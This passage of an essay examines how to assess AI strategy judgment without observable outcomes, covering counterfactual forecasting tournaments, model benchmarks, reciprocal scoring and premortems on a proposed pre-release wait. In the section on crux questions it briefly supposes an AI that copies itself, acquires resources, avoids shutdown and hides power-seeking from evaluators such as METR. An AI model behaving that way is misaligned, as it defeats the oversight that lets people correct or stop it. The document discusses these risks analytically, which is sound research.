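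Strategists can forecast the intermediate effects of almost any proposal. The first strategist could predict how many serious faults researchers will find during the waits, and the second could predict how far foreign companies will catch up. Suppose the first gives a 30% chance that the American lead will have shrunk a year after the law takes effect, and the second gives 70%. If it does shrink, the evidence favours the second strategist's view of competition by 7 to 3. But the lead might have shrunk without the law. The two may also still disagree about how much a smaller lead adds to the risk of catastrophe, which they have no way to test.

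Claims about the past can get a similar partial test. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) want historians to state what they expect unopened archives to show, and how confident they are, before anyone looks. One historian they mention concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had effectively ceased to matter in 1940, but documents found later showed that the debts caused friction for decades. A strategist could likewise write down why she thinks an AI company delayed a model, and check her account if a lawsuit makes the company's emails public. Emails can show what executives believed and intended, but they give only indirect evidence of what the executives would have done under a different law.

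### Worlds that researchers can rerun

In a simulation, researchers can observe the outcomes of both the choice made and the alternative. IARPA, which ran the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, built its FOCUS programme on this idea. It did so because, according to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, organisations draw lessons from beliefs about what would have happened if they had acted differently, and hardly anyone had measured how accurate those beliefs are.

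Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round, in which 30 superforecasters answered 100 questions over a year. The questions were about four simulations, including a pandemic and the strategy game Civilization V, in which the computer played every side. In one case, the forecasters read a report on a game in which the Inca had become the leading power by turn 500, then judged how the Inca would have done if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers could score the answers because they had rerun the game many times with that one change.

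The superforecasters' team came first, 0.6 standard deviations above a control group of students training to be intelligence analysts. This is the best evidence for premise 3, because the team's members had been selected for predicting real events well and also judged the effects of changes well. Epidemiologists who had advised them on the pandemic did far worse when they answered the questions themselves.

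The skill behind the superforecasters' records may not explain their whole advantage, though. Raytheon BBN, a research company, used intelligence and personality tests to recruit members of the public in Dayton, Ohio, and took them through an eight-step process that alternated individual and group work. These recruits had no forecasting record, yet they finished 0.37 standard deviations above the control group, about 60% of the superforecasters' lead. The superforecasters had also been free to simulate 50 games of Civilization, which gave them 300 examples of how a civilisation fares, but nobody can try out a 60-day wait 50 times beforehand.

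FOCUS scored predictions against the average result of many reruns with one thing changed. This is much closer to strategic choice than an ordinary tournament question is, because participants had to predict what would have happened under different conditions. But the researchers picked the changes, so participants didn't have to invent options, weigh values or carry anything out.

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on Freeciv, a free game similar to Civilization. The models forecast how games would develop and predicted how much particular changes, such as extra money for one civilisation, would alter them. A model would score 1 for predicting the size of these effects perfectly and 0 for always answering "no effect". With a full view of the game, all eleven scored below 0. Most predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but they predicted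 about as large an effect from placebo changes, which did almost nothing, as from real ones.

Four of the models then advised an AI player. The table's first three columns show each adviser's skill as a percentage of the way from a simple baseline to the estimated best possible score. The last column shows the difference between the player's score with advice and its score for plans it revised without help.

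| Adviser | Forecasting | Inferring hidden traits and rules | Predicting effects | Change in player's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 37% | 3% | 27% | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34% | 20% | 38% | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 26% | 19% | +1.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24% | 12% | 20% | +0.19 |

Kimi K3 was the best forecaster of the four and the only one whose advice made the player do worse. The models ranked in the same order on the value of their advice as on skill at inferring hidden traits, but with only four advisers, this would happen by chance one time in 24. Some of the evidence also favours premise 3. The models' overall scores, which combine all three skills, had correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with their results on real-world forecasting leaderboards, although each comparison covered only four to six models. Good forecasters may therefore also tend to be better at judging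 effects, even though the best forecaster in a small group can still be a bad adviser. Whether people show the same pattern is unknown.

### Picking winners

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested people and language models on real ventures, which is closer to a funder's work. The ventures were 30 American technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. Forecasters read anonymous summaries of about 500 words each and judged which projects would raise the most. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects.

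The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.74 with the amounts raised. The correlation was 0.45 for the best investor, 0.19 for the managers' combined ranking and 0.04 for the worst investor. With 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be luck.

The forecasters' ranking changes when they are judged by how much money their top picks raised. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, while the best investor's top five raised 50%. One project collected almost $482,000 and another $10, so nearly all the value came from spotting a few large successes. A rank correlation penalises mixing up two failures as heavily as mixing up a failure and a large success. In AI strategy, too, a few decisions may matter more than all the rest, and a forecaster can have an excellent average score while getting those few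 wrong.

Despite its title, the paper tested forecasts of other people's spending. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that they left out rivals' reactions, long time horizons, and outcomes that depend on how well a firm carries out its own plans. All of these matter for a law on AI. The paper also cites earlier research in which experience carrying out projects made entrepreneurs worse at predicting when products would reach the market, so skill at carrying out plans and skill at predicting don't necessarily grow together.

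The study also did not measure what difference an investor's support would have made. A funder might have to choose between two AI safety projects. The first has an 85% chance of success without her support and a 90% chance with it, while the second has a 10% chance without it and a 40% chance with it. A perfect forecaster would tell her that the first is more likely to succeed. If she funds it for that reason, she adds 5 percentage points to its chances, when she could have added 30 to the other's.

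## Assessing judgment when outcomes never arrive

The senator choosing between two advisers on Amodei's wait will see at most one of the futures they disagree about. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, calls a judgment verifiable if someone can eventually compare it with the right answer, as with a forecast of tomorrow's temperature. An estimate of how much a law lowers the risk of catastrophe is unverifiable. The book proposes grading such judgments by the process that produced them.

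Some errors can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. If one adviser says a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by two months and another says eight months, at least one of them is wrong by three months or more. Kahneman and his co-authors call this scatter "noise" and distinguish it from bias, the error that remains after many judgments are averaged. They compare measuring noise to looking at a shooting target from behind, where the spread of the holes is visible but the bull's-eye isn't. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%.

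The book also includes a checklist for someone observing a group decision. The observer checks whether the group asked how similar cases had turned out, whether members formed their own opinions before hearing one another's, and whether they looked at the evidence before settling on a conclusion. A senator's aide could check an adviser's work on the wait in the same way. But the evidence that these habits help comes mostly from judgments with known outcomes, such as hiring and short-range forecasts, so the aide would be assuming that they also help with AI strategy. An adviser could also follow every step and still be wrong about how AI companies behave.

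### Rating the same proposal twice

Shanteau, whose lists of professions Kahneman and Klein drew on, wanted a way to recognise experts in fields without right answers. In 2003 he and David Weiss published a measure that they named the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, partly after the statistician William Cochran, whose idea they adapted. They reasoned that an expert should give different ratings to different cases and the same rating to the same case. The index divides the variance between cases by the variance between repeated ratings of one case:

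index = [r · Σ(Mᵢ − M)² / (n − 1)] ÷ [Σ(xᵢⱼ − Mᵢ)² / (n(r − 1))]

Here a judge rates each of n cases r times, xᵢⱼ is the jth rating of case i, Mᵢ is the average rating of case i, and M is the average of all ratings. The factor r puts the two variances on the same scale, so random ratings give an index of about 1 when there are many cases.

Suppose a funder asks three advisers to rate four proposals from 0 to 10, and a month later slips the same proposals, lightly disguised, into another batch.

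| Proposal | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying campaign | 9, 8 | 8, 5 | 1, 2 |
| Testing laboratory | 6, 7 | 4, 7 | 4, 3 |
| Training course | 4, 3 | 6, 3 | 6, 7 |
| Public exhibition | 1, 2 | 2, 5 | 9, 8 |
| **Index** | **38.7** | **0.7** | **38.7** |

Ruth's average ratings are 8.5, 6.5, 3.5 and 1.5. The variance between her cases is 2 × 29/3, or about 19.3, and the variance between her repeats is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives an index of 38.7. Omar's repeat ratings of each proposal differ by three points, so his index is below 1 and the funder has no sign that he can tell the proposals apart.

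Lena ranks the proposals in exactly the opposite order from Ruth and gets the same index, though at least one of them must be badly wrong about which proposals are good. An adviser who added two points to every rating out of optimism would also keep the same index, and one who rated proposals by their length could get a better index than Ruth.

A low index is more informative than a high one. If a judge's long-run index is 3 with two ratings per case, stable opinion accounts for (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or half, of the variance in a single rating. The correlation between a single rating and the proposal's real quality therefore can't exceed √0.5, or about 0.71, and may be far lower. So the funder can reasonably disregard Omar's ratings, but she still has to choose between Ruth and Lena.

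The test is harder to run for laws, because an adviser will remember judging a 60-day wait last month and there aren't 20 comparable laws to put in between. The senator could instead invent variants that differ only in irrelevant details, such as the name of the sponsoring party, and see whether the advice changes.

### Predicting what other good forecasters will say

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a measure that brings in other people's opinions. It works like this:

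1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong track records and divide them into two groups that cannot communicate.
2. Everyone estimates the same quantities, for example how many people will die in a pandemic if nothing changes and how many if the government imposes a mask mandate at once.
3. The organisers pay each forecaster according to how close the forecaster's answer is to the other group's median.

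Because the policy takes effect immediately, forecasters don't have to think about what would lead a government to adopt it. They get their scores within days, even on questions that no event will ever settle.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why forecasters should aim for the truth. If they all expect each other to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. They could also all choose a lazy answer such as zero. Karger and his co-authors show that this stops being worthwhile if everyone knows that at least one participant always works hard, the prize is large enough, and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. The last assumption is doubtful in AI strategy, since Amodei and Lifland have both worked hard on the question of slowing AI down and reached different answers.

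In an experiment in June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers promised prizes to one group for accuracy and to another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and offered a control group only a lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people paid for accuracy, −0.52 for those paid to match the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, people paid for accuracy did slightly better than those paid to match the panel (−0.61 against −0.51). Paying people to match a skilled panel therefore works almost as well as paying them for accuracy on questions where the panel is itself accurate. The 17 superforecasters in the study scored −0.87.

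In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters used the method to estimate how 13 policies would change American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to have the largest effect, saving more than 40,000 lives that year. They expected contact tracing and bans on gatherings of more than 50 people to do relatively little, and later studies supported this. The same studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy, but governments often imposed looser orders than the one in the question.

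Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their true beliefs, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. The method gives dissenters a reason to shade their answers. In the model that Karger and his co-authors use, a forecaster loses α times the squared distance from the truth, because she cares about it, and π times the squared distance from the panel, because of the prize. Her best report is a weighted average:

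report = (α · her own estimate + π · the panel's expected estimate) / (α + π)

If she puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30%, expects the panel to say 10%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth, she will report 15%. The senator would then greatly underestimate how much she disagrees with the panel.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call measures based on other people's judgments a silver standard, with real outcomes as the gold standard. They would trust these measures only where they have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict facts that someone can check. They suggest asking both kinds of question together, so that a forecaster who gives an estimate for 2040 also predicts another team's median and is scored on that prediction right away. They would also have teams predict which explanations other teams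 will find insightful.

### Arguments graded by opponents

A senator could skip the numbers and ask how good an adviser's reasoning is. She probably can't grade an argument about AI risk herself, and the adviser's friends are poor graders. A better procedure has four steps:

1. The adviser writes out the case for a recommendation.
2. Someone who knows the subject and rejects the recommendation restates the case until the adviser accepts the restatement as fair.
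3. The opponent grades the facts, whether the conclusion follows from them, and how well the adviser has answered the best objection.
4. A second opponent, who rejects the recommendation for different reasons, does the same.

Praise from an opponent is stronger evidence of a sound argument than praise from a friend, because opponents are less willing to praise bad work. Suppose friends praise 90% of sound arguments and 70% of flawed ones, while opponents praise 40% of sound arguments and 10% of flawed ones. Friends are then only about 1.3 times as likely to praise a sound argument as a flawed one, while opponents are 4 times as likely. The senator would learn less from an opponent's criticism, since on these figures opponents withhold praise from 60% of sound arguments.

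Some disagreements are much easier to settle than others. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recorded pairs of AI safety researchers discussing research proposals they had scored differently. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Confusing text or uncertainty about the task explained another 11%. A conversation can clear up all of these. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. Christiano and his critic likewise reconciled their investment figures but not their verdicts on human feedback.

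Debating skill can also distort the grades. Goldman, in his essay on how novices choose between experts, warned that quick, smooth replies may show only that a person is practised at replying. Written exchanges and hiding the adviser's name both reduce this problem, though in a field as small as AI strategy an opponent will often recognise the author.

### Two tests of research judgment

Two groups of researchers have tested AI models on choosing what research to do, which is close to strategic judgment. One group judged the models' choices against results, and the other against expert opinion.

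*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) judged models by their results on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code in every run. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the baseline. A model that reached the same score as the expert in half the computing time counted as twice as skilled. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

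This is a kind environment by design. Scoring a solution usually took less than ten minutes, and the scores had little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the skill of an earlier model, Opus 5, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, both drops could be due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also supplied the problems, so they did not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving, which is closer to what a strategist does.

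Baig and his co-authors compared models' judgments with researchers' opinions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The team then chose 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was highly confident in both scores and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They measured how often each model preferred the same proposal as that researcher. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so for 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for random guessing.

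The human figure depends heavily on how the team selected the pairs. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 49% overall but 68% on the judgments in which researchers reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with people from a different discussion pair, so partners persuading each other can't fully explain the higher agreement. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that the models had no chance to discuss and revise. The reply accepted this but defended giving models more time to reason as the fairer equivalent.

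Opus 5 roughly matched the best human experts at choosing experiments on those four problems and scored near chance on the safety proposals. It may be good at one task and bad at the other, as a human professional can be. But a low score against a standard of opinion can also mean that the experts are wrong. If the labels pick the better proposal with probability e, the model does so with probability m, and their errors are independent, they will match with probability

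e·m + (1 − e)(1 − m)

If the labels are right 90% of the time, a match rate of 60% means the model is right 62.5% of the time. If the labels are right only 60% of the time, a model that was always right would also match 60% of them.

The researchers' agreement with one another is evidence against the second case, but it is weaker evidence than it first seems. If two researchers are equally accurate and err independently, agreement of 77% means that each is right about 87% of the time, and the model about 64%. But all ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and people who trained in the same programmes and read the same papers probably share some errors, which raise agreement without raising accuracy.

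A model can also score badly by judging proposals on a different criterion. The team had a model write each proposal in answer to a question, then told both the human researchers and the models being tested not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. The models often did so anyway. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions but, by inference, only about four of the 18 labels on pairs whose proposals answered the same one. When the team removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Other failures look more like inconsistency. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points, and the models whose probabilities changed most tended to match the experts least.

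The weakest model that Baig and colleagues tested matched about 41% of the labels. With 92 pairs, a model choosing at random is unlikely to score below about 40%, so even the weakest model may have been choosing at random. A model that reliably scored lower would have a stable preference for what the experts reject, and one could predict the experts' choices by reversing the model's. Its choices would be consistent, like Lena's ratings, but nobody could tell from the score whether the model or the experts had better judgment.

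In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked models to choose among future directions for a piece of research and compared the choices with those its authors made. They did not call disagreement with the authors an error, and they counted stable disagreement separately from wavering. This is a sensible way to report results when the standard is opinion, and one could report a human strategist's results the same way.

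### Errors that a whole group shares

In August 2020, the two teams of forecasters expected 280,000 Americans to die of COVID-19 that year, in their median estimate. Just under 379,000 did. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and there had been almost 317,000 by the end of September. The forecasters had worked separately and carefully, and a colleague who predicted their medians exactly would have earned the largest prize. Nothing in the reciprocal scores could have warned anyone that the estimates were too low. (The forecasters did give wide ranges, and the figure for 2020 was near their 75th percentile. A bad estimate of total deaths also doesn't necessarily spoil a ranking of policies.)

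The other measures have the same weakness. A judge who shares everyone's mistake will repeat it consistently, and an opponent who shares it won't object to it. Adding more judges helps little. By the formula given earlier for correlated questions, ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.8 independent judges. AI strategists get much of their feedback from one another, so their errors may well be correlated too.

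It is hard for a group to check for errors its members share. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI models with what scientific communities went on to publish. The models' ideas matched the published ones at 18% of the rate that human researchers' ideas did. Experts also reviewed some of the proposals without knowing which were by AI, and gave the lowest marks to those whose ideas no human paper shared. That is some evidence that those ideas were poor rather than opportunities the scientists had missed, but reviewers who shared a blind spot in their field would probably have marked them down too. AI graders may not be independent either, since Trehan and Chopra found that different models shared some of the preferences that set them apart from human authors.

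If the typhoid physician had taught ten colleagues to feel patients' tongues as he did, each would have given the same verdict on the same tongue twice and could have predicted the others' verdicts. A rival who disputed which bumps mattered, but accepted diagnosis by tongue, would have found the reasoning sound. To discover the mistake, someone would have had to compare patients the physicians had touched with patients they hadn't.

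The senator has no such comparison for the wait, but she can choose graders who are less likely to share mistakes, such as a bank supervisor, an arms control negotiator and an engineer from a rival company. If they all thought an adviser's case was strong, their agreement would be better evidence than the same verdict from three of the adviser's colleagues. They would also agree less often, and when they disagreed, she couldn't use any of these measures to determine who was right.

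## Giving strategists better feedback

A senator can evaluate her advisers carefully and still find that they all learned from misleading experience. Hogarth proposed making the environment kinder, so that people see more of the results that matter, sooner and with less distortion. AI strategists can get some feedback sooner and practise with simulated feedback where the real feedback can't be sped up.

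### Questions chosen for what they would reveal

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them which events before 2030 would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100 was 0.1%. The other eleven were specialists, with a median of 25%. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical specialist spent 31. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six specialists had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had begun paying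 to AI risk.

Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. They then made forecasts about 33 candidate "cruxes", events whose outcome would shift their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and their own forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap to 21.5 points on average, a reduction of about 5%. If ten such questions each removed 5% of the remaining gap, about 60% of the original gap would be left. Real questions about AI overlap, so ten of them would remove less.

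Part of the reason is that a person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because that possibility alone would push the average past 0.1%. The two sides also expected the important events at very different times. The specialists' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and people can't learn much about events that distant from the news of the 2020s.

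McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a procedure for writing more informative questions:

1. An interviewer asks an expert how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100.
2. The expert names events that are at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a good deal, usually along one path through dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070.
3. The expert gives a new estimate on the assumption that each event has happened.
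4. Question writers turn the events into questions with dates and rules.
5. Forecasters say how likely each event is and how far it would move them, and the researchers rank the questions by how much uncertainty about extinction each should remove.

Interviews with 24 people produced 75 questions. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have done something on the scale of keeping 5% of adults from voting in a national election, or freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year. Eight superforecasters then rated a selection. The questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative about extinction as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, but still weak in absolute terms. The question about voting and assets would remove about 3.6% of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction, compared with about 0.3% for the best platform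 question. The platforms weren't trying to inform anyone about extinction, but the gap suggests that people can build a long record on popular AI questions without learning much about the danger.

Eight raters are very few. The ratings also depend on what people say they will conclude, and nobody can check whether they do until the questions resolve. The interviewers didn't require the links in a tree to be causal, so preventing an event might not make anyone safer even if the event is an excellent warning sign. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds. If they did, they may have noticed something real, or the whole group may have drifted together.

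Well-chosen questions mainly get strategists feedback sooner. They don't make the AI systems of 2030 resemble the stronger ones that strategists worry about. The specialists say they will worry less if METR finds nothing alarming by then. That is reasonable, but METR would also find nothing alarming if the systems were the patient, power-seeking AI that Karnofsky described.

### Predictions attached to grants

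Funders can also write down what they expect from each grant and check later. Open Philanthropy's staff do this with probabilities and dates, for example a 70% chance that a grantee will have staff in at least two more European countries by January 2018. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions, and Open Philanthropy had scored 743 of them as true or false. Grouped into wide bands, the results look like this:

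| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 86 | 17% |
| 20–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40–60% | 251 | 53% |
| 60–80% | 224 | 67% |
| 80–100% | 49 | 80% |

This is good calibration, except for the predictions above 90%, of which only five in eight came true. The Brier score was less impressive, at 0.217, when always predicting 50% would score 0.25. Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, splits the score into three parts. It starts with 0.250 for the uncertainty in the events themselves, adds 0.004 for miscalibration, and subtracts 0.037 for the staff's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. So the staff's probabilities roughly matched how often events happened, but they couldn't separate the successes from the failures very well, perhaps because they made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes.

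They also didn't seem to be getting more accurate over the years, though this analysis was exploratory and the mix of grants may have changed. The apparent lack of improvement fits Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that outcome feedback alone did little to improve people's judgment.

Open Philanthropy didn't sort these predictions by type, so there is no count of how many concerned effects, such as a change in the world that the grant brought about, and how many concerned outputs, such as a new office. Strategists would most like to know that split. A reader suggested sorting the predictions this way and was told it would probably be impossible on that scale. The seven examples Open Philanthropy published give a rough idea. Three are about the grantee's hiring or activities, two are about opinions, such as whether a trusted expert will think the work very good, and one is about a vaccine trial.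 The remaining one, on companies' promises to stop caging hens, is the only one that credits the grantee with helping to cause anything, and it doesn't estimate what would have happened without the grant. Open Philanthropy accepts that it may never know whether its money caused a grantee's success.

Like an investor's decision journal, written predictions guard against faulty memory but not against the treatment effect. They could help more with the missing cases. Some of the predictions that nobody scored were about grants that were never made. With a few emails, a funder could ask a sample of rejected applicants whether they published their reports anyway. Comparing them with funded groups would still mix the effect of the money with the funder's skill at choosing, unless a lottery had decided some of the grants.

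How predictions are worded also matters. Only 2% of Open Philanthropy's predictions were about something bad happening, so its staff had almost no practice at forecasting harm. For a grant like the one to OpenAI in 2017, the useful predictions might have been about harm, for instance that within six years a rival would cite an OpenAI product as its reason for releasing a model early.

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes similar work at a charity evaluator, which had resolved 198 of its 660 forecasts. GiveWell was slightly too confident both that things would happen and that they wouldn't. The most practical finding was that GiveWell and its grantees expected things to happen sooner than they did. For example, GiveWell forecast what its updated estimate of a water programme's value would be, but lacked the data to make the update by the deadline. This lesson probably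 carries over to AI strategy better than most, because it concerns how organisations behave and depends little on what they work on.

### Simulated experience

A computer can simulate more cases when the real world supplies too few. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) gave people with varying levels of statistical training, including none, seven well-known probability puzzles, such as the chance that two people in a group share a birthday. Participants answered with and without a simulation that showed them one outcome at a time, as many times as they liked. In a second experiment, people used a statistical model to make investment decisions. After watching simulated outcomes, even participants without statistical training gave mostly accurate answers in both experiments.

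*Using simulated experience to make sense of big data* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2015) describes a test of 257 economists. Despite their training, many of them read a standard table of results and thought the outcomes far more predictable than they were. *Communicating forecasts* therefore recommends that forecasters give decision makers a simulation to play with instead of a description. A senator could run Gould and Bostock's model a hundred times and see how widely the delay from a 60-day wait varies. She would probably understand the variation better this way than from a sentence giving a median and a range.

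One objection is that a simulation teaches only what its designers already believed. The puzzles avoid this problem because they have correct answers, which the simulation reproduces, so the learning setting matches the target exactly. But no one has the correct model of an AI race. Suppose a game's designers decide that rival companies will secretly break a 60-day wait 70% of the time. A player who runs the game 1,000 times will learn that figure to within a point or two and feel experienced. If real companies would cheat only 20% of the time, each extra run will make her more confident in the wrong figure.

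The objection has less force when people play the parts, because the designers who write the rules don't script the bargaining. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which players represent governments and AI companies, and facilitators decide what follows from their moves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, a 2024 paper by Gruetzemacher and three colleagues, describes 43 of these games. Races between companies tended to destabilise the game, and players often reached international agreements that then came under strain.

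In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green tested whether such bargaining helps predict real outcomes. He compared three ways of predicting how six actual conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, had ended. Role-players reached the real outcome 64% of the time, while game theorists predicted it 37% of the time and people using unaided judgment 28%. So acting out a conflict can reveal something that reading about it doesn't. But this evidence is about people, and in a game about advanced AI, somebody has to decide how the AI behaves. That part of the game again depends on the designers' assumptions.

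The accounts of Intelligence Rising are facilitators' observations and don't show that players made better decisions afterwards. Organisers could learn more by having players write down forecasts before and after a game and scoring them against real events. Metaculus took a step towards this in 2023 with a two-day workshop where professional forecasters and specialists used scenarios and forecasts together to assess AI policies. Designers who disagree could also build rival versions of the same game. If a 60-day wait worked out well both in Lifland's version and in one by somebody who fears Chinese competition above all, the result would depend less on either designer's assumptions.

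### The premortem

A premortem is cheaper than a simulation and takes less than an hour. Klein described it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007:

1. The team learns the plan in detail.
2. The leader announces that the plan has gone ahead and has failed badly.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure.
4. The leader goes round the room, starting with whoever is in charge of the project, and each person reads out one reason that nobody has yet given. They continue until the lists run out.
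5. The person in charge goes through the combined list afterwards and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

When a group assumes its plan has already failed, criticism becomes part of the job, so a junior official can doubt the minister's favourite bill without seeming disloyal. Having people write down their thoughts separately stops the first speaker from shaping what everyone else thinks.

The best direct test I know of would be hard to call decisive.

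Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic, some by premortem and others by ordinary criticism or by listing pros and cons. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan the most. Lower confidence helps people who began overconfident, but the experiment didn't show that the premortem improved anyone's plan.

In a premortem on Amodei's wait, officials might imagine that it is December 2029 and the law has failed, then write down why. One might write that companies split every large upgrade into small ones, so that no single model counted as significantly more capable. Another might write that the agency couldn't hire enough people who understood the models. Each reason suggests an early sign to look for, and adding a date and a rule for judging the outcome turns that sign into a resolvable question. Without that step, a premortem produces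 no feedback.

It also biases a discussion against acting, because the team imagines only the plan failing. Officials should hold a second session in which they imagine that Congress rejected the wait and disaster followed. Even then, they can list only the failures that someone in the room can think of.

### Commitments in stages

Strategists can get practice from some policies if a government first tries them on a small scale. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why this is hard. People can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but by the time they know what harm it will do, changing it has become difficult. He advised choosing policies whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and corrected easily.

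The gain depends on how good the feedback is. Suppose a law has an even chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point a year or of raising it by 1 point a year. Passed for four years, it does no good on average. Now suppose Congress passes it for one year, then renews it for three if a review finds that it works. With a review that is right 75% of the time, the law lowers the risk by 0.75 points on average:

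0.5 × (1 + 0.75 × 3) − 0.5 × (1 + 0.25 × 3) = 0.75

With a review no better than a coin toss, the average gain is zero again, and the staging has achieved nothing.

Amodei's proposal already has stages of a sort, since the wait would begin at 60 to 90 days and an agency could lengthen it. A government could add a public record, made before the first wait begins, of what it expects to see. Three effects look measurable:

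| Effect | What officials would forecast | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Late discoveries | The share of serious faults that evaluators find after day 14 of a wait | If nearly all appear in the first two weeks, the remaining weeks add little safety |
| Evasion | The share of a company's AI research computing that the new model directs during the wait | If the share is large, a longer wait won't help until inspectors can enforce it |
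| Foreign competition | The change in the gap, in months, between the best American and Chinese models on a fixed set of tests | If the gap shrinks faster than forecast, the wait costs more than its supporters expected |

Officials would have to define a serious fault in advance and name someone outside the agency to judge the results. They should also forecast what each quantity would be without the law. Nobody will be able to score that second forecast directly, but Anthropic's 14-day wait can provide a rough comparison for the first row.

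Officials could do better by setting the length of some waits at random. Suppose there were 12 waits in a year, six of 30 days and six of 90. If the short waits revealed an average of four serious faults each and the long ones eight, and the faults were independent of one another, officials would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twelve waits would be a tiny experiment, but they would provide far more evidence than anyone has now.

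The results of a low-stakes trial may not hold when the stakes are higher. Companies may behave well while Congress is deciding whether to renew the law. Foreign rivals may ignore a short wait but exploit a long one. The faults in next year's models may not resemble those in the models that could do the most damage. The policy is also only partly reversible, because repealing the law would not restore a lead that American companies had lost in the meantime. The two strategists who agreed about the risk under the law but not about the risk without it could agree on all three rows of the table and still vote differently.

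Time may also be short. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed in June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030. If governments wait that long to begin, they may complete only one or two rounds of trial and correction before AI systems become much more dangerous.

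### Drifting towards what can be scored

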